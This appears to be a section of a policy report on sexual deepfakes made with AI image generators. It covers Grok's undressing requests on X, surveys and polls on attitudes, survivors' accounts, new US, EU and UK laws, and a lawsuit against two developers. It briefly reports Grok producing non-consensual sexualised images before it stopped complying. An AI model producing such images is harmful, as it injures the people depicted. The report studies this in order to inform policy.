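Requests to Grok are some of the best evidence on how users respond to refusals. ISD found more than 428,000 posts on X asking it to change women's clothing or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most date from the two weeks or so before 11 January. Users still posted about 33,000 such requests in February and 15,000 in March, after Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Most requests stopped within weeks, although publicity had also faded and some users may have switched to another tool. The requests that continued required no more skill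 than before.

One weakness of dividing users into casual and determined is that a determined person may be unable to run a model. Someone who posts a colleague's photograph on a request board every day for a week is determined but unskilled. Filtering the training data of an open model would not directly affect that person. It would help only by slowing down the makers who might answer the request, or the operators of a service the person could pay instead.

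Withholding an image generator most directly affects people who use the developer's own product, as Grok's users did on X. For everyone else, the effect depends on whoever runs the tool they use. A pupil who uses a nudify website would be affected only if its operator had planned to use the new model. Even then, the pupil might miss out on better images or video but could still make a fake of a classmate, because the site already produces still images.

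The effect of withholding a new model depends on which models these services already run, and that evidence is missing. If most operators use altered versions of a few open models, the next developer's decision to release or withhold a model could change what sites with tens of millions of monthly visitors can offer. The decision would make little difference to their customers if operators mostly use small programs built for undressing people, or models they have already downloaded.

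## How researchers, the public and lawmakers have responded

Surveys leave little doubt that most people condemn sexual deepfakes, but they reveal much less about what people want developers to do. Since 2025, several governments have begun to limit developers' choice about whether to publish image generators.

### Attitudes to making, sharing and looking

Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 people in the United States to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. Each person read three of 18 short scenarios, which varied who made the video (a partner or a stranger), what it showed the respondent doing (performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something) and why it was made (for harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure). Respondents rated how acceptable it was to make the video, share it or look for it.

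In a typical scenario, about 90% thought making the video was unacceptable and 94% thought sharing it was, but only 53% objected to someone seeking it out. Opposition was strongest to sexual videos. Even when a partner made one for their own pleasure, 82% found it unacceptable, whereas only 32% objected to a partner making a video of them playing a sport for entertainment. The most common objection was the lack of consent. One person called a sexual video "a violation of my body". A few were more tolerant, saying they could not stop someone fantasising about them, or that a video did no harm if nobody shared it.

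These respondents came from a paid survey panel, so they may not be typical of the country. The ten-country survey, which questioned 16,693 adults in mid-2023, found a similar order. Participants rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Sharing a sexual deepfake of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than viewing one, and whether the person was famous made almost no difference. About 1% of participants said they had made such a deepfake, though the results do not show which tools they used.

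For *‘It’s still abuse’*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They too found strong condemnation, along with low familiarity with the technology. Respondents were more critical of images of a partner than of a celebrity, and more critical of images made for distribution than of those made for the maker's own use.

People are also more lenient when a question describes a specific scenario. In a survey commissioned by British police, one scenario involved someone who makes an intimate deepfake of a partner, tells the partner about it, and shares it after an argument. The technology news site DIGIT reports that 13% of respondents thought this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and another 9% were neutral.

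Someone who sees little harm in a sexual deepfake that nobody else will see has less reason to resist a convenient tool. Laws against sharing do not cover private use, and victims rarely find out about it, so limiting the tools may be one of the few ways to prevent it.

### Polls about companies

After the Grok episode, pollsters began to ask what AI tools should be allowed to make. YouGov polled Britons in January 2026 (*AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons*) and asked 1,082 American citizens similar questions in April (*AI Usage*, 2026). The table shows the share who said AI tools should not be allowed to make each kind of image. "Undressed" images show someone in, for example, underwear, lingerie or a bikini, but not nude.

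| Kind of image | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit, of children | 92–97% | 92% |
| Sexually explicit, of real adults without their consent | 92–97% | 88% |
| "Undressed", of children | 96% | 90% |
| "Undressed", of real adults | 87% | 76% |
| Realistic images of public figures | 72% | 59% |

Each person in the American survey saw only ten of 15 items, so about 720 people answered each one and the figures are less precise than if the full sample had answered every item. The majorities against sexual images are still far too large to be due to chance. The last row is more surprising, because a ban on realistic images of public figures would also prevent much harmless satire.

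These questions concern what a tool produces, so a hosted service with a good filter would satisfy the respondents as well as an unpublished model would. Another British poll, YouGov's *Would you support or oppose making it illegal for AI companies* (2026), came closer to asking about supply. It asked 5,357 adults about a ban on supplying "tools designed to create intimate images of people without their consent", and at least 64% supported it. But the wording describes a nudify service, and few developers would say they designed a general image generator for that purpose.

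Polls suggest that people want to hold both users and companies legally responsible. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, questioned 975 American voters in January 2024, when fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift were in the news. AIPI's *Poll* reports that 91% would hold people who create such images legally liable, and 87% would hold companies "creating AI models for deepfake porn" liable. That phrase could mean only companies that build models for that purpose, or any company whose model people use in this way. AIPI also found that 86% supported a law requiring companies to restrict their models to prevent such use.

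A second poll found less agreement about punishing individuals. Williams (2024), in *Poll*, reports that 56% of 1,136 registered voters surveyed that September favoured criminal penalties for people who create or share these images, while nearly a third were unsure. Some voters may support liability but not prison, since liability can mean paying damages. The poll's wording also affected the answers. When the question used the term "nonconsensual AI-generated intimate imagery", 77% wanted platforms to remove it immediately after a report, compared with 87% when the term was "sexually explicit digital forgeries".

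None of these surveys asked whether a company should withhold a general image generator. *Behind the Deepfake*, a 2024 study of 1,403 British adults, asked what the government and social media platforms should do, but didn't ask about developers. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) asked people to rank who was most responsible for harmful AI content, and only 12% ranked the platform first, but the question was about political content.

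A useful poll would have to mention the downsides of withholding a generator. It could ask whether a company should withhold one that millions of people would use harmlessly, if some would use it to make sexual images of others and a slightly worse tool was already available. Support would almost certainly be lower than the 88% who want AI tools not to make explicit images of people without their consent.

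### The people in the pictures

When X limited Grok's image generation to paying users in January 2026, some of the harshest criticism came from people it had depicted. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, said users had turned photographs on her profile into explicit images, including some that showed her as a minor. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, quotes her as saying the limit was "not effective at all", because many of the accounts targeting her were already paid and verified. She also objected that the limit left victims to report the abuse and police to trace the users.

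The British prime minister's spokesperson called the paywall "insulting" to victims and said it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, doubted that payment details would help to identify offenders, since people can give false information and use temporary payment methods. This weakens the argument that a paywall deters abuse by making users traceable, though someone acting on impulse is unlikely to take these steps. The paywall probably reduced the number of images, but paying users could still make them, so victims have little reason to be grateful.

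Other survivors have concentrated on removal and compensation. The activist news site YAC News reports in *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026) that Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl, spent eight and a half months trying to get images of herself taken off Snapchat. Molly Kelley, a law student in Minnesota, learned that a family friend had made sexual deepfakes of her and about 80 other women, but she knew of no law he had broken. One determined maker can evidently target far more people than the two assumed in the worked example.

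In November 2026 Paris Hilton, who says strangers have made more than 100,000 sexual deepfake images and videos of her, lobbied Congress for a right to sue. Her team had found sexual deepfakes online of 83 of the 156 women it counted in Congress. A study in December 2024 had found them of 25 women. The rise is steep, but the two counts may not have covered the same websites.

These survivors' requests would help after someone has made an image. Flynn et al. (2025), who studied both victims and perpetrators in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, argue for acting earlier. They want countries to cooperate in regulating the availability of deepfake tools and the searches and advertisements for them, as well as punishing offenders.

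### Researchers, performers and child-protection groups

Researchers who favour open models generally accept that developers should take precautions, but worry about who will bear the burden. Kamachee and colleagues say that staged release may be harder for small developers and academics than for large companies, which can afford to run a hosted service while they look for misuse. They also think voluntary openness about safeguards is unlikely to last, because developers that publish details of their tests face scrutiny that those publishing nothing avoid. A law requiring every developer to disclose its precautions would remove this disadvantage.

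Henry and colleagues are wary of relying on technical fixes or punishment. They recommend combining better data governance, education about sex and consent online, and restorative justice, in which offenders help repair the harm. Education might deter pupils who think fake nudes are a joke, but probably not people who sell them.

Artists and adult performers who want to make consensual sexual images have a different complaint, which appeared in the backlash against Stable Diffusion 2. The public is less hostile to them than the polls might suggest. Most respondents in the study by Brigham and colleagues cared more about consent than nudity. Of 154 people, 116 found it totally acceptable for partners to make real intimate images together with consent, while none found it totally acceptable for a partner to secretly make a synthetic one.

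Performers also have an interest in what developers train on. Kamachee and colleagues note that some research datasets contain sexual images collected without their subjects' consent. Removing these images would respect those people's wishes but could take away a tool that other performers want. The researchers suggest collecting images only from people who agree to it, which would address both concerns if developers could gather enough images.

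Child-protection groups have pressed for testing before release, but a tester who succeeds in producing CSAM may commit a crime. The British government therefore proposed a legal defence that would let AI developers and designated bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, check whether a model can make such images. Police Professional's *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes* says the announcement came as the foundation's reports of AI-made CSAM rose from 199 in January to October 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. The legal risk may be one reason so few developers of open video models mention tests for this material.

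Common Sense Media surveyed 1,314 teenagers in the United States and found that some were making sexual deepfakes as well as seeing them. In *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, the group advises families to discuss sexual deepfakes before anything happens, but adds that families need the technology industry "to step up".

### Whom the new laws bind

For some years governments mostly asked companies for promises. In September 2024 the White House announced that Adobe, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and others would take voluntary steps against sexual deepfakes of adults as well as children. According to Williams, they agreed to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". A company that decided its model needed the images could keep that promise without removing any.

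Newer measures are harder to ignore. Some bind people who make or share an image, some the platforms where it appears, and a few the developer of the image generator.

| Measure | Who must comply or may have to pay | Would withholding a generator be enough? | Would filtering be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | People who publish images; platforms | No duty for developers as such | No duty for developers as such |
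| DEFIANCE Act (US bill) | People who make or share images | No duty for developers as such | No duty for developers as such |
| Act 827 (Arkansas) | People who make or share images; developers and providers of generators | Yes | If a court finds it reasonable |
| 2026 bill (Utah) | Generation services; platforms | Yes | Possibly, with other safeguards |
| AI Act ban (EU) | Suppliers of AI systems; organisations that use them | Yes | If regulators find it reasonable |
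| Planned supply offence (UK) | Suppliers of tools designed for this abuse | Yes | Probably unnecessary for a general generator |
| Class action (US) | SpaceXAI and Stability AI | It would have avoided the claim | It might help the defence |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This should spare people like Elliston Berry months of waiting, although the only careful study of the Act's effects ended before the removal requirement took effect. Government Technology reports that experts regard the Act as a "drop in the bucket" compared with the wider risks of deepfakes.

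The Act does not regulate image generators, so a developer could publish an unfiltered one without breaking the law. It also does not obviously help a victim whose abuser keeps the pictures to himself. Because the Act covers images but not models, it does not require a site to delete a model of an actress. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names included terms often associated with this abuse. The names do not prove what the models are for, but the Act may leave out many models made for this abuse.

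The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, but as of late November House leaders had scheduled no vote. The bill expires if the House does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, according to YAC News. Even if it passes, a victim will have to find out who made the image, and that person may have no money to pay damages.

Some American states have gone further than Congress. Arkansas's Act 827 lets the state sue developers that lack "reasonable safeguards". The governor signed it on 17 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing criminal and civil penalties for the unlawful creation or distribution* (2025). The bill's text, Arkansas legislature's *HB1529* (2025), also requires that a "prompt-based" technology generated all or most of the unlawful image. This condition could exclude older undressing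 programs that need only a photograph and no written prompt, even though undressing people is their only purpose.

In 2026, the Utah Legislature passed a bill that bars generation services and platforms from distributing fake intimate images unless they have obtained and verified the consent of the person shown. Companies that break the rule may owe damages, but a safe harbour protects those with reasonable safeguards. The rule suits hosted services, which can check each request. The developer of an open model cannot verify consent once people run the model on their own computers, though it may fall outside the bill if it never distributes the images.

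### The European ban

The European Union has the broadest rule. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on these tools. The Council, which represents the member governments, added one in March 2026, and the European Parliament called for something similar. The Grok episode happened between the proposal and the Council's addition, and politicians cited it directly. The speaker of Poland's parliament, for example, used it to argue for a national law on digital safety (Fortune, 2026). Lawmakers seem to have responded mainly to a company's failure to restrain its tool, but other companies' filters probably made it easier to argue that safeguards were practical.

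The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, and its ban on these systems has applied since 2 December, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Breaches carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) summarises the agreement behind the law. It bans putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making CSAM or intimate images of people without their consent, and supplying a system without reasonable measures to prevent such use. The ban also applies to "deployers", those who use a system, but the AI Act's definition excludes private, non-professional use. National criminal law therefore still governs cases such as a pupil making a fake nude from a classmate's photograph.

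The rule on reasonable measures matters most to developers of general image generators. A company that keeps its generator in-house puts nothing on the market and cannot breach the rule. One that hosts a generator can cite its filters, monitoring and user bans as reasonable measures. The rule is harder to apply to open weights, because the AI Act treats a model as a component of an AI system and the prohibition covers systems. A developer might therefore argue that the duty falls on whoever builds an app with its weights. If regulators reject that argument, they will have to decide whether filtering the training data is a reasonable measure when further training can undo it.

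Researchers disagree about how much protection filtering gives an open model. Developers could continue to publish filtered models if regulators regard the work of retraining them as a real barrier, but would have to withhold the weights if regulators decide that filtering gives no protection. The ban is only days old, and no regulator has had time to settle the question.

Britain has concentrated on tools made for abuse. In January 2026 the government said it would make it a crime for companies to supply tools designed to create intimate images without consent. That offence would apply to the operator of a nudify service, but probably not to the developer of the general model the service runs on.

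### The lawsuit against two developers

American courts may decide how far a developer's responsibility extends before Congress does. Huo (2026) reports in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* that new plaintiffs have joined a lawsuit against SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Stability AI. The plaintiffs say people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children.

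The case is unusual because it covers both a hosted generator and an open one. SpaceXAI could have refused a request, whereas Stability AI may never have known who was using its model. If a court held only SpaceXAI responsible, developers would have a legal reason to publish weights instead of hosting a service. If it held both companies responsible, publishing an unfiltered open model would become a serious financial risk.

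One obstacle to such claims is Section 230, an American law that shields online companies from liability for what their users post. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford University, told Fortune that it is unclear how the law applies to Grok, because the platform itself was generating the images. She thought the laws on child sexual abuse material posed the biggest liability risk. If she is right, a suit on behalf of people depicted as children might succeed where one on behalf of adults would fail.

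### Free speech and excessive blocking

Critics of these measures fear they will suppress lawful expression. In Britain, the party leaders Nigel Farage and Kemi Badenoch treated the row over Grok as a free speech issue, according to *Rats in a Sack*, an opinion column in The New World that is hostile to both. The concern has a legal basis where the law protects consensual uses of these tools, because a ban on the ability itself would be easier to challenge there than a law requiring consent or reasonable safeguards.

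Supporters reply that sexual deepfakes also silence people. In *Addition to the AI Act*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) say that such images mostly target women and discourage them from taking part in democratic life. They welcome the European ban for this reason, but warn that lawmakers must design it carefully to avoid banning legitimate uses.

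The final European text makes some allowance for that. Cuatrecasas explains that altering a picture does not count as "manipulation" if the change neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual act shown. A software maker therefore does not break the law when someone uses its product to brighten a holiday photograph or remove a stranger from the background.

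A vague standard may still lead companies to block too much. If a developer can't tell what counts as reasonable, the safest choice is a strict filter, and earlier filters have removed many harmless pictures, particularly of women. Platforms have a similar incentive under the Take It Down Act. With 48 hours to judge a complaint, a site may delete a lawful photograph because checking it would take too long. The usual reply is that a site can restore a photograph it removed by mistake, but nobody can recall a sexual image that has already spread. This argument is persuasive for individual pictures but weaker for generators, because a developer that removes an ability before training can't easily restore it for the people who had a good use for it.

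European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objects mainly to how the EU made its law. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that lawmakers rushed the ban into a package that weakened other parts of the AI Act, although the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. EDRi also points out that companies may still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU, so a European firm could stop offering a nudify service to Europeans and continue to sell it elsewhere.
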